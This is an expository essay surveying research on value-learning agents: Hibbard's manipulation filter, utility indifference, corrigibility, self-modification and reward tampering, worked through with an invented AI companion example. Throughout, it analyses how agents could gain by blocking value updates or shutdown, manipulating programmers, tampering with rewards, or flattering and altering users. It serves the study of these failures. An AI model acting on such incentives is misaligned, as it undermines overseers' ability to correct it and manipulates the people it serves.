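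Even an accurate agent that never tries to change people might do so by accident, and it would then have little reason to undo the change. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system that considers only the next step does not show Bob conspiracy theories while he dislikes them, but keeps showing them to him if he has already become a believer. Hibbard's agent could change people through a random or forced action during training, and the changed people would then judge its later actions.

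The rule that protects unaltered people can also give the agent a reason to keep them as they are. At twenty-five, the woman rates late nights 0.6 and would rate the quiet evenings of her thirties 0.4. If the companion did something now that kept her a night owl, her present self would rate the next ten years higher than if her tastes changed and the companion followed them. The action would therefore score well, unless at twenty-five she already cared about being free to change her mind.

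## Judging every action by people at one date

The other choice keeps *l* at *m*, the step at which the acting agent started, and sets *k* to a single date *k*(*t*) for all the actions the agent scores before its next decision. Hibbard requires this date to be at or after *m* and to move forward as *t* grows, but he sets no schedule. Suppose the companion moves it once a year, on the woman's birthday. While she is twenty-five, the companion has her self as of her twenty-fifth birthday score everything in the record, including the purchase of the flat above the bar. A year later it discards these scores and has her twenty-six-year-old self score the whole record again. When the date reaches her thirty-fifth birthday, her thirty-five-year-old self, who can't sleep, gives the purchase a low score.

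The same people score every action, so no action can score higher because its judges were more lenient. With a moving date, the three flattering acts score 3, 9 and 9. With a common date before the flattery began, all three score 3. With a common date after it, all three score 9, and so does the ordinary help that came earlier. Hibbard concludes that the agent's model will learn no connection between the agent's actions and changes in human values.

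One drawback is that the model of people is also fixed at step *m*. The companion runs it on ever longer records of the woman's life, but if the model was wrong at the start about how people respond to things, the error stays in the scores. Hibbard objects to this choice for a different reason.

### The step that the agent may remove

The agent's definition moves the date *k*(*t*) forward as time passes. But the agent chooses its actions with a program that was learned from scores that all used one value of *k*(*t*), and that treats the date as fixed. Hibbard warns that this inconsistency may lead the agent to remove the step that moves the date. He sees this as part of a wider problem, that an agent maximising something under a constraint has reason to remove the constraint.

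Suppose people rate two ways of life as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Present way of life | New way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Today's people | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Later people | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The companion will keep arranging late nights, which the woman's younger self rates 0.6, until the date moves to her thirty-fifth birthday. It will then arrange quiet evenings, which her younger self rates 0.4. An agent that scores by today's people and foresees the update therefore gains 0.2 a step by blocking it. Her older self loses 0.3 a step, but the agent doesn't count her ratings. Even if blocking the update took a whole step that today's people rated 0, the agent would lose only 0.6 and would recover it in three steps.

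Today's people could remove this gain if they cared enough about the update. They rate whole worlds, so they might give a lower rating to a world in which the companion no longer listens to anyone. But they would have to lower their rating of every later step by more than 0.2 for that reason alone. They may also not notice that the companion has stopped listening, because in Hibbard's scheme they see each world only on a short simulated visit.

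As with the moving date, the agent could also get the 0.2 by keeping the woman a night owl.

The example assumes an agent that looks ahead. The argument is weaker for Hibbard's self-modeling agent, which learns from its record. After the date has moved to her thirty-fifth birthday, her present self scores the years on both sides of the move. She gives the late nights before it 0.5 a step and the quiet evenings after it 0.8, so the last update looks like an improvement in the record. A simple program would predict the same of the next one. To see a reason to block that update, the agent needs a program that can work out that past updates moved towards its present standard and that the next will move away from it. Hibbard says only that the inconsistency "may" lead the agent to change its definition, which seems appropriately cautious.

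Hibbard proves that an agent that plans ahead with unlimited computing power will not choose to change its utility function. At each step, the agent picks an action and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow from then on. If switching to another policy were strictly better than keeping the present one, the other policy would have to achieve more after at least one possible observation. But the present policy already picks the best action and the best successor policy after every observation, so the agent never has a reason to switch. This is welcome if the utility function is right. However, the proof covers only changes that the agent chooses for itself. Hibbard's updates to the function happen whether or not they score well, so the agent's preference for its present function gives it a reason to get rid of them.

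Hibbard suggests that the agent's set of actions exclude any that directly rewrite its program. This helps against the crude cases, but the agent could still build another machine that rewrites the program for it. He thinks such indirect routes are too complex and subtle for a simple filter to catch, so the designers have to remove the agent's motive to rewrite its program.

### Having values while learning them

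Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, asked under what conditions an agent has no such motive. His agent assigns each candidate utility function a probability of being correct, updates the probabilities on evidence, and maximises the probability-weighted sum of the utilities. The agent can ask its programmer a question, but it can also predict the answer. It could then avoid the question, phrase it in a leading way, or wait to ask until the programmer is tired.

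His example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a probability of one half to the view that only cakes are valuable and one half to the view that only deaths are. Before acting, it can ask which view is right, and it will believe the answer.

Suppose first that the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths immediately, without asking, is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The companion makes the same mistake when it uses today's judges to assess what it will do for tomorrow's judges.

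His first condition requires the agent to judge each future action by the values it will hold in the world where it takes that action. A cake baked after the answer "cake" then counts as 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" count as 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

This isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values stay evenly divided until it hears the word. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, and not asking leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would scheme to get the answer confirmed. Armstrong adds a second condition, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this condition, no action may change the probability the agent expects to give any utility function. An agent that knows it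 will hear "cake" must already value cakes, just as someone who is certain of tomorrow's evidence should take it into account today.

Even this leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will learn which before it acts. If it makes whichever is easier, its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to announce that the right value is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make one item of the right kind, for a utility of 1, so it avoids the announcement. It does so even though cakes and deaths each have a probability of one half both before the announcement and, on average, after it. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probabilities to stay the same given any fact the agent might learn, such as "cakes are easy".

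An agent that met both conditions would have nothing to gain from steering its own learning. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build one and that the last condition may be too strong to be useful. That condition also treats the correct values as something the agent finds out, an idea that later work on uninfluenceable learning develops. But the woman's tastes at thirty-five did not exist when she was twenty-five.

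### Compensating the agent for the change

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for accepting the update, but the reward has to be exact. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Corrigibility* for a simpler kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. In an invented example, carrying on is worth 10 to an agent, shutdown gives it a reward *c*, and its programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can manipulate them to lower that probability to a tenth or raise it to nine tenths, but carrying on is then worth only 9. It gains by lowering the probability if *c* is below 7.75 and by raising it if *c* is above 10.25. The less the agent gives up to manipulate them, the narrower the safe range around 10 becomes.

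The second case is at least as worrying as the first, because an agent that can't reach the button might do something alarming so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues also considered penalties for deceiving or manipulating the programmers. They thought the agent would only search for ways to influence people that the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

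Armstrong had proposed making an agent indifferent to such a button in 2010, and in the 2015 paper he extends the idea to changes of values. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, its new utility becomes

*v* − E(*v*, if the switch happens) + E(*u*, if the switch fails)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. E stands for the expected total. The formula takes away what the agent expects to earn under the new values and gives it what it would have expected under the old ones.

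Suppose the companion has ten steps left when the update arrives, with no discounting. It expects 10 × 0.8 = 8 under the new values, and would have expected 10 × 0.6 = 6 under the old ones. Its new utility is *v* − 8 + 6. The companion expects 8 − 8 + 6 = 6 if the update happens and 6 if it fails, so it gains nothing by blocking the update. After the update, the companion can't change the 8 or the 6. Quiet evenings then give 6 and late nights give 5 − 8 + 6 = 3, so it arranges quiet evenings.

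The formula needs a real possibility that the switch fails. Armstrong sends the signal through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent then behaves as if each coming switch were certain to fail, although it correctly predicts that the switch will almost certainly succeed. He prefers this to giving a powerful system a false belief, which might have unpredictable effects elsewhere in its reasoning.

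He proves that the agent also gains nothing by influencing which values it will get next. If the companion made the woman easier to please before her birthday, *v* would give a higher total, and the formula would subtract exactly that much more. So indifference removes the motive to block the update and the motive to alter people beforehand.

It does this by making the agent indifferent to everything its future values will care about. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The companion would commit the woman to living above the bar for twenty years to make this weekend's party slightly better, even if it knew she would soon hate the noise. It would also alter her tastes if that were convenient and she did not object now. Armstrong calls this behavior a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, but grants that it may be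 undesirable. He also repeats two concerns from *Corrigibility*: the agent may have no motive to maintain the machinery that updates its values, and it may build other agents that lack it.

### Three ways to value a future with different values

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general account of when an agent will change its own goals. In its model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can select any function, and its choice depends on how it values the future. The paper compares three ways an agent might value the future.

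A hedonistic agent rates each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to switch to a function that gives the top rating of 1 to everything. With γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 10, the most any plan could be worth, whatever the agent does in the world afterwards.

An ignorant agent rates the future by its current function and assumes that it will keep acting on it, whatever changes it makes to itself. A change of values doesn't affect its calculation, so it neither seeks nor avoids one, and it may damage itself by accident.

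A realistic agent also rates the future by its present function, but it correctly predicts that a changed agent will act differently. It makes only changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its present function. Hibbard had proved that some best policy never modifies itself, provided the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that every best policy avoids harmful changes.

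In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. The hedonistic agent types in one that always returns 1. The realistic agent predicts that it would then stop trying to win, which scores badly under its current utility function, so it doesn't use the bug. The theorem doesn't cover whether the realistic agent would tamper with the program that reports who has won.

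In this model only the agent can change its function, but the three ways of valuing the future apply equally well to an update by the designers. With the ratings from the blocked-update example, each agent expects the following at every step after the update is due:

| Agent | Rates the future by | Expects to act on | If the update happens | If it blocks the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later values | its later values | 0.8 | 0.6 |
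| Ignorant | its present values | its present values | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | its present values | its later values | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent welcomes the update, but it would prefer an update that made people rate everything 1. This is the problem with a moving evaluation date when an agent plans ahead. The realistic agent blocks the update, which is the problem with a common date. So the two sides of Hibbard's dilemma correspond to the hedonistic and realistic ways of valuing the future, and the ignorant agent fits neither side.

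Everitt and colleagues recommend the realistic agent. They measure performance by the agent's initial utility function, so the realistic agent does best almost by definition. But they admit that it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken function. If it is supposed to learn its values by changing its utility function, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Hibbard's designers want the companion to act at random now and then during training, and a realistic companion could have reason to remove this random behavior too.

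### An agent that leaves the change out of its plans

Five years later, a paper with two of the same authors, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), presented the ignorant agent's way of planning as a possible solution. It studied agents whose users can update the reward function, the program that scores each state of the world. It starts with an agent that evaluates its plans with its current reward function. If users replace that function from time to time, the agent may work towards one thing this week and undo it the next. The paper calls this time-inconsistency and distinguishes agents that take it into account when planning from agents that ignore it.

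An agent that considers time-inconsistency predicts that a later version of itself will pursue a different goal, and has reason to prevent this. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if it will control all its future actions and always use its present reward function. When the user changes the function, the agent starts planning with the new one. It may know that an update is coming, as long as it doesn't take the update into account when comparing plans. Since it plans as if it will act the same way with or without the update, it sees nothing to gain from blocking it.

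The paper compares these agents in a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Walking over the user's square corrects it. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The agent that considers time-inconsistency avoids the user and the switches, and keeps collecting rocks. The agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no reason to detour around the user, so it walks over the user's square, which corrects the reward function, and then collects diamonds.

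These results come from reasoning about ideal agents and depend on assumptions. For the agent that ignores the change, Everitt and colleagues assume that its reward function has no direct effect on the world, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has at the time. The first assumption fails if, for example, people or other machines can inspect the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like. The agent then has a reason to change or keep its goals to win their cooperation.

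Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, an ordinary training method, tends to produce agents that ignore the change, while some versions of a related method, SARSA, tend to produce agents that consider it. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will next take the action it currently rates highest. SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can include the effects of an outside change.

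An agent that ignores the change has no reason to protect its reward function, so if a bug or a stranger alters the function, the agent follows the altered version. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether protection against accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. The companion's designers would have to protect the updating step themselves, because the companion wouldn't.

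The agent also can't prepare for what people will want later. An agent that expected its goals to change might keep several options open and take more care over side effects. The companion that ignores the next update will buy the flat above the bar, as Armstrong's indifferent agent would, because neither plans for a change in its goals. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining such planning with uninfluenceable learning, so that the agent can anticipate new values but has no reason to stop its users from changing how it learns them.

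Although the companion has no reason to block its own update, it still has a reason to stop the woman's tastes from changing. Its reward function may have no direct effect on the world, but her tastes do, because she acts on them. If she will stay at home at thirty-five whatever the companion proposes, the late nights will end even though the companion expects to go on arranging them.

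## Hibbard's filter, and what counts as manipulation

Hibbard resolves the dilemma by keeping the moving date and adding a filter. People as they were just before each action still rate its outcomes, but the agent also checks how people at later dates rate them. If the later people rate them higher, the action scores 0. He intends the filter to catch actions that make existing people easier to please or create new people who are easier to please.

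The filter is part of the score, so the agent learns about it from its record, along with the rest of its values. A separate ban on altering people would be a constraint on whatever the agent maximises, and Hibbard thinks an agent has reason to remove constraints.

### Comparing the people before and after

To apply the filter to the action at step *i*, the agent computes the action's past value several times. The outcomes, the discounting and the model of people stay the same, and only the date of the people who do the rating changes. For every step *n* from *i* to the present step *t*, Hibbard defines

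δₜ(*i* − 1, *n*) = *pv*ₜ(*i*, *i* − 1, *n*) − *pv*ₜ(*i*, *i* − 1, *i* − 1)

The last term is the action's ordinary score, given by people as they are just before the action. The second-to-last term is the score that people at step *n* would give. Suppose the companion finds the woman a better flat, and she thinks equally well of it before and after the move. Then δ is 0, no matter how much the flat improved her life. δ is positive only if her later self rates the same life in the same flat higher than her earlier self did.

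Hibbard offers three conditions, and the designers have to choose one:

1. No δ is above 0 (the strict condition).
2. The δs for all the later dates add up to at most 0 (the plain sum).
3. The δs add up to at most 0 after the agent multiplies each by *n* − *i* + 1, so that later dates count for more (the weighted sum).

An action that meets the strict condition also meets the other two. The plain-sum condition limits the average δ. Hibbard describes the weighted-sum condition as a limit on the slope of a regression line, the straight line that best fits the δs over time. This is correct only if the line must pass through the origin, which represents the people just before the action, whose δ is 0 by definition.

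An ordinary regression line, which can start at any height, may give a different answer from Hibbard's formula. If δ is −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 on three successive steps, an ordinary line rises by 0.1 a step, and the action would fail, although nobody rated the outcomes higher than before. The weighted sum in Hibbard's formula is −0.3 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −1, so the action passes.

Three short sequences show how the conditions differ:

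| δ on three successive steps | Strict condition | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, −0.2 | fails | −0.1, passes | −0.5, passes |
| −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | fails | −0.1, passes | 0.2, fails |
| 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 | fails | 0.1, fails | −0.2, passes |

The sequence −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 could come from a change that the woman resents at first and later approves of. Her early resentment outweighs her later approval in the plain sum but not in the weighted one. If the approval lasts for two more steps, the plain sum rises to 0.1 and the action fails the plain-sum condition too. The two conditions therefore tend to give the same result for lasting changes and different results for recent ones. The agent's latest action has only one later date, so all three conditions are the same for it.

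All the limits are exactly 0, which leaves no room for error. A real system could only sample some runs of the simulation, so its past values would contain random errors. Suppose an action changed nobody, and the agent compares people before the action with people at ten later dates. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the action meets the strict condition only when the earliest of the eleven values is the highest, which is one chance in eleven. It meets each of the conditions based on sums about half the time. The agent would therefore give a 0 to half or more of its harmless actions. Rounding past values more coarsely would remove small errors, but it would also hide small alterations, which can add up over many actions.

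There appears to be no published reply to the filter itself, so objections to it have to come from working through the definitions.

### What happens to the gain from altering people

The filter works as Hibbard intends for an agent that plans ahead. In Hibbard's utility function for such an agent, a step scores 0 unless every action so far meets the condition. After one alteration, later steps therefore also score 0 for as long as the altered people remain too generous about the past. With the filter, altering people in the help-or-alter example totals 0 over three steps instead of 2.1, so the agent helps.

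This penalty is severe. Under the plain sum, if people have become more generous by accident, the agent gets 0 at every step until the sum comes back down. The agent can bring the sum down by making people harder to please for a while, and then it can get more than 0 again.

The self-modeling agent already preferred helping, which scores 6, to altering people, which scores 3. The filter lowers the 3 to 0. This agent's weak point was a record in which three acts of flattery scored 3, 9 and 9. The filter lowers the first score to 0 because that act changes the woman. The other two acts take advantage of the change, but they still score 9 because she had already changed before them, so δ is 0. The average for flattery drops from 7 to 6, the same as for ordinary help, and a fourth act of flattery raises it to 6.75.

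The filter also removes the scores of the help that came before the flattery. The altered woman rates everything 0.9, including the earlier evenings when the companion only helped her, so those evenings now have a positive δ under all three conditions and score 0. A program that predicts one average score per action would then predict 0 for help and 6 for flattery, which is a worse mistake than the predictions of about 6 and 7 it would have made without the filter.

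This happens because Hibbard treats δ as the increase in value that an action caused by changing people, but δ includes every change between that action and the later date, whatever caused it. A program that kept track of when the woman changed could correct for this, but it would be longer. The designers could instead compare her only with herself one step later. Then no action would lose its score because of a later one, but the filter would miss any alteration that takes longer than a step to appear.

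A score of 0 is also a limited penalty for the self-modeling agent. Suppose a new entertainment has a 30 per cent chance of making people easier to please, which would score 0, and otherwise scores 9. Its expected score is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is higher than the 6 for ordinary help, so the agent takes the risk.

### Education, treatment and growing older

People can become easier to please for good reasons. Suppose the companion suggests an evening class in music and then books a series of concerts. Before the class, the woman would have rated those evenings 0.5, and after it she rates them 0.7. With γ = 0.9, the past value rises from 5 to 7, so δ is 2 and the suggestion scores 0. If the class had made her more critical and she rated the same concerts 0.3, the suggestion would have passed the filter and kept its score of 5.

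This is awkward for Hibbard, who hopes that better education will sharpen the distinctions people draw between good and bad outcomes. People who draw sharper distinctions will rate good outcomes higher. If the years after a school opens go well, its former pupils may rate those years higher than they would have without the schooling, and then the decision to open the school scores 0.

Medical treatment can have the same result. A depressed woman may rate most of her life 0.2, then rate the same life 0.6 after successful treatment. By the filter's standard, the treatment made her easier to please, so the companion gets a 0 for suggesting that she see a doctor, even if she had badly wanted to get better while she was depressed.

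δ can rise even if her values haven't changed. If the woman expects, after her short simulated visit, to dislike a quiet street and then finds that she enjoys it, she has corrected a mistake. δ rises just as it would if the companion had changed her values.

Changes that would have happened anyway also cause trouble. Suppose the companion has to choose between two flats. At twenty-five, the woman rates life in the quiet flat 0.7 and life in the noisy one 0.6. By thirty-five her tastes have shifted with age, and she rates them 0.8 and 0.5. She prefers the quiet flat at both ages. But the quiet flat's past value rises from 7 to 8 as she gets older, so it scores 0. The noisy flat's past value falls from 6 to 5, so it keeps its score of 6. An agent that learned from such a record would choose noisy flats.

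A change of mood across the whole population would affect δ for every action. If people become more contented because the economy is doing well, δ rises for every earlier action. Those actions may then all score 0, leaving the agent unable to tell good ones from bad ones by their scores. If people become gloomier, δ falls, and an action that made people easier to please can pass the filter. To correct for this, the agent would need to know how people would have changed without the action. Later researchers have tried to estimate that by comparing the agent's policy with inaction.

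Deaths lower δ too, because the dead count as ratings of 0. Suppose everyone rates the outcomes 0.6, a tenth of them die of old age, and the agent alters the rest so that they rate the same outcomes 0.66. The average is now 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.594, which is below 0.6, so the alteration passes the filter. If contented children join the list, the average rises, and harmless actions may fail the filter.

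### Alterations that pass

Hibbard's filter allows any action that makes people harder to please, since δ is then negative. Hibbard was trying to remove a way of gaining high scores, and making people discontented doesn't obviously produce high scores. But the filter leaves out much of what a definition of manipulation should cover.

Suppose the companion keeps mentioning small slights by the woman's friends. She used to rate an evening with them 0.8 and now rates it 0.3, while her rating of an evening at home with the companion stays at 0.5. If she has spent her evenings at home, δ is 0, because it compares ratings only of what actually happened. The ordinary score gives some protection while her earlier self does the scoring, because she would give evenings with friends an 8 and evenings at home a 5. Once her changed self does the scoring, evenings at home still score 5 but evenings with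 friends score 3, so the companion has a reason to keep her at home.

The agent also averages over everyone, so if it made half the population enthusiastic about its work and the other half bitter, the two changes could cancel and leave δ at 0.

The filter also does not stop the companion from keeping the woman a night owl. Her later self then gives the same ratings as her earlier self, so δ is 0 and the action passes.

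### How a change came about

δ records whether people's ratings rose. It says nothing about how they rose, and several writers think that this is what separates manipulation from other influence. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, the alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate and others not. An AI system, on this view, should avoid causing illegitimate changes and should also avoid preventing legitimate ones. Hibbard's filter addresses only the first of these aims.

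Ammann uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when they judge a government by its procedures. A change in a person's values also changes the standard by which they would judge it, so it is unclear whether the change should be called good or bad by the old values or the new ones. It is easier to assess how the change happened. Ammann's tentative test is how far the person determined the change themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

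She illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One man finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he enjoys it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A third person watches whatever a recommender system offers, including many jazz videos, and becomes obsessed. Ammann regards the man's change as legitimate and the cult member's as illegitimate. She finds the recommender case unclear, because the viewer took little active part but could still have stopped. All three now rate an evening of jazz higher than before, so the filter would treat them alike.

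The test has its own difficulties. A patient can't stop an operation halfway through, but she may have had excellent reasons to agree to it. Children don't choose most of their schooling, and Ammann says her account still needs work on parenting and education. The test gives a clear answer for the evening class, but a value-learning agent would also influence children.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation using four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve its objective. Influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of it. The paper finds problems with all four features and doesn't combine them into a definition.

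On covertness it comes closest to a rule. If a person knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion. If she knows about it and doesn't agree, they call it coercion. Manipulation is then what happens without her knowledge. The cases come out as follows:

| What the companion does | Hibbard's filter | Ammann's test | Awareness and consent |
|---|---|---|---|
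| Secretly makes the woman approve of anything | scores 0 | illegitimate | manipulation |
| Suggests a music class, which she takes because she wants to enjoy concerts more | scores 0 | legitimate | persuasion |
| Finds a flat that she comes to like more with age | scores 0 | no change for the companion to answer for | no influence on her tastes |
| Secretly turns her against her friends | passes | illegitimate | manipulation |
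| Openly makes her feel guilty until she gives up her friends | passes | illegitimate | coercion |
| Secretly keeps her a night owl | passes | prevents a legitimate change | manipulation |

The filter agrees with the other accounts only about the companion that secretly makes her approve of anything. Hibbard designed the filter for that case and did not offer it as a definition of manipulation.

Not everyone would call the guilt trip coercion. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips as a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since the victim may know what is going on. They accept that more covert influence is on average more manipulative, and treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation that sometimes misleads. Their point about guilt trips seems right for the companion, whose owner may well notice that it sulks whenever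 she goes out.

Manipulation doesn't require lies either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about real, recent plane crashes. The companion might mention real slights by the woman's friends and leave out their kindnesses, and every statement it made would pass a fact-check.

### Incentive, intent and harm

Intent is harder to apply to the companion that chooses flattery for its average score, the highest in its record. Under one set of conditions that Carroll and colleagues report, adapted from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The flattering companion predicts only a score. It doesn't foresee that the woman will come to depend on flattery, so by these conditions it doesn't intend her dependence.

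Another test in the same paper gives a different answer. Researchers change how the system's actions affect people and check whether it adapts to keep its influence. If flattery stopped making the woman easier to please, the companion's later scores would fall and it would learn to do something else. Its behaviour therefore depends on its influence over her, even though its program contains no plan to influence her.

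A definition of manipulation that doesn't mention intent would also cover accidents, such as a random action during training that might change someone's values without her knowledge. Carroll and colleagues think it is too broad to call such an action manipulation when the system doesn't take it consistently. This matters less for a filter, which is meant to keep the agent from learning to repeat the action. The action may be worth discouraging whether or not anyone would blame the agent for it.

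*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a way around the question, which is to attribute an incentive or intention to an AI system based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. As in negligence, a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody wanted it. A company that sells an AI companion that flatters its users could foresee some dependence, whatever the program was computing. The paper also points out that harms that seem trivial one at a time, such as leaving laundry undone because of a video, can add up to years. In such a case, δ for a single action might be too small to register.

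Calling an influence harmful requires saying what the person would have been like without it. The simplest method compares her with how she was at the start and counts any significant change as harm. Carroll and colleagues object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, as when a news service brings someone's beliefs up to date. Hibbard's filter also compares people with how they were at the start. It counts only changes that raise people's ratings, so it allows some harmless influence that the simplest method would count as harm, but the objection still applies, as the two flats and the music class show.

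Carroll and colleagues object to the cautious alternative of treating all intentional influence as manipulation, because almost any system in contact with people influences them, and some are useful only because they do. A program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and students may have asked for that. The companion is similar, since its reminders would be no help to the woman if they never affected what she did.

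Hibbard's filter has one practical advantage over these accounts. The agent can compute δ from ratings it needs anyway, whereas nobody has given it a way to measure self-determination or awareness. Carroll and colleagues propose asking people about the influence itself. For example, a social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and, after a change, whether they approve of the change.

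Hibbard's agent could put both questions to its simulated people. Before the music class, the woman could say that she hopes to enjoy concerts more, which would distinguish the class from flattery. Her approval afterwards would be weaker evidence, because a person the agent had altered to approve of everything would also approve of the alteration. The approach also leaves some value judgements to the designers. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform's interests may conflict with what its users say they want, and that it may be wrong to respect some of those wishes.

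### Estimates of failure in place of a proof

Hibbard's filter gives a 0 to past actions that altered people. Whether this prevents similar actions in the future depends on how well the agent's model generalises from past actions to future ones, and Hibbard concedes that he finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will. He suggests estimating the probability instead, so the case for safety would rest on statistical confidence.

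Whether the agent avoids new kinds of manipulation depends on what it learns from the zeros in its record. Suppose several of them are for different kinds of flattery. One program that fits them gives 0 to flattery, and another gives 0 to anything that makes people easier to please. Only the second would also give 0 to a drug with the same effect that the agent has never given anyone. But the second program has to predict changes in people's ratings, so it is probably longer, and the agent prefers short programs. Hibbard's ready-made program parts could include pieces of the rating procedure, which would shorten the second program.

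Hibbard also gives a 0 to every action in the record from before the acting agent started, whether or not it altered anyone. This includes all the ordinary conversations that the surrogates had with people. The agent has to learn that these actions score 0 because of their date.

And if the agent has never made anyone easier to please, it has no relevant zeros to learn from. The designers could supply some during training, but only by letting the agent alter real people.

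An estimated probability of failure also has to be very low to be reassuring. If each action has a one in a thousand chance of altering people, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of a thousand actions does so is about 63 per cent. A companion might take a thousand actions in a week. One failure could be enough, because a permanent alteration changes who does the scoring from then on.

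Hibbard proves that an agent that plans ahead will not choose to change its utility function, and the proof also covers the filter, which is part of that function. But the self-modeling agent violates some of the proof's assumptions. It only approximates its best action, it doesn't evaluate its choices by working out its own future policy, and it may choose at random. Its surroundings can also modify it other than through its observations, for instance by damaging its hardware. Hibbard claims only that the agent's learned model is probably approximately accurate.

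He doubts that any agent in the real world could do much better, because its model of the world can only be approximate and it needs some prior assumption about which models are likely. Anything it proved about people would hold only with some probability. He adds that even the laws of physics aren't settled. These are good reasons not to expect certainty, but the probability of failure could still be large, and he gives no figure for it.

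Hibbard also says he has an ethical obligation to point out a weakness of his proposal, its complexity. He lists eight parts and says that a complex proposal is likely to contain errors. One such error may be that a single alteration removes the scores of earlier help, which happens because the filter interacts with another of the parts, an agent that learns from its own past scores.

Hibbard proposes that the designers estimate and reduce the errors in the observing agent's model and in the resulting ratings, and let nothing act until both are below a limit set in advance. They would also test the design in a simulated world built from the same model. The simulation would run to the end before anyone looked at it, so that the AI inside could not talk to the people outside. The designers would then explore the future that the AI had brought about.

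They could use such a test to check whether the simulated people had become easier to please. But Hibbard doesn't claim that the simulation would be accurate. It would show the future that the agent expects, so if the agent's model underestimates how much flattery changes people, the simulated people will hardly change and the design will pass the test.

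## Values as a fact the agent cannot influence

Several researchers have tried to design value learning so that the agent treats people's evaluations as evidence about something already settled. The agent gains by learning the answer and has nothing to gain by changing it, much as a doctor who orders a blood test learns the patient's blood group but can't change it by choosing a different laboratory. Such an agent would have no reason to make its evaluators more generous, whereas Hibbard's filter penalises an agent that has done so.

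### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey proposed an early version of this idea in 2011. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it with an agent whose programmers press a button whenever they like what it does. A capable agent will try to take control of the button. The programmers could instead build a box into the agent that issues the rewards, but an agent that seeks a high output from the box will tamper with it. Dewey's agent uses the box as it is now to score the expected outcomes of its plans, so a plan to tamper with the box scores badly.

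The box still has to contain the right utility function. Nobody knows how to write that function, so Dewey let the agent learn it. The designers supply a prior, which assigns starting probabilities to candidate utility functions and determines how evidence changes those probabilities. The agent acts on the resulting estimate.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking it. An agent that correctly locates value in human beings might still hand out the drug, because people who want only the drug are easy to satisfy. Suppose the companion can either give the woman evenings that she rates 0.6 by her present values, or drug her, which she rates 0.1 by those values, and then satisfy her completely for a score of 1. If its learning rule infers her values from whatever she is seeking at the end, drugging her scores 0.4 more than the evenings. If the rule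 treats nothing she does after taking the drug as evidence about her values, drugging her scores only 0.1, and the companion chooses the evenings. The safety of the design therefore depends on what the designers take her behaviour to be evidence of.

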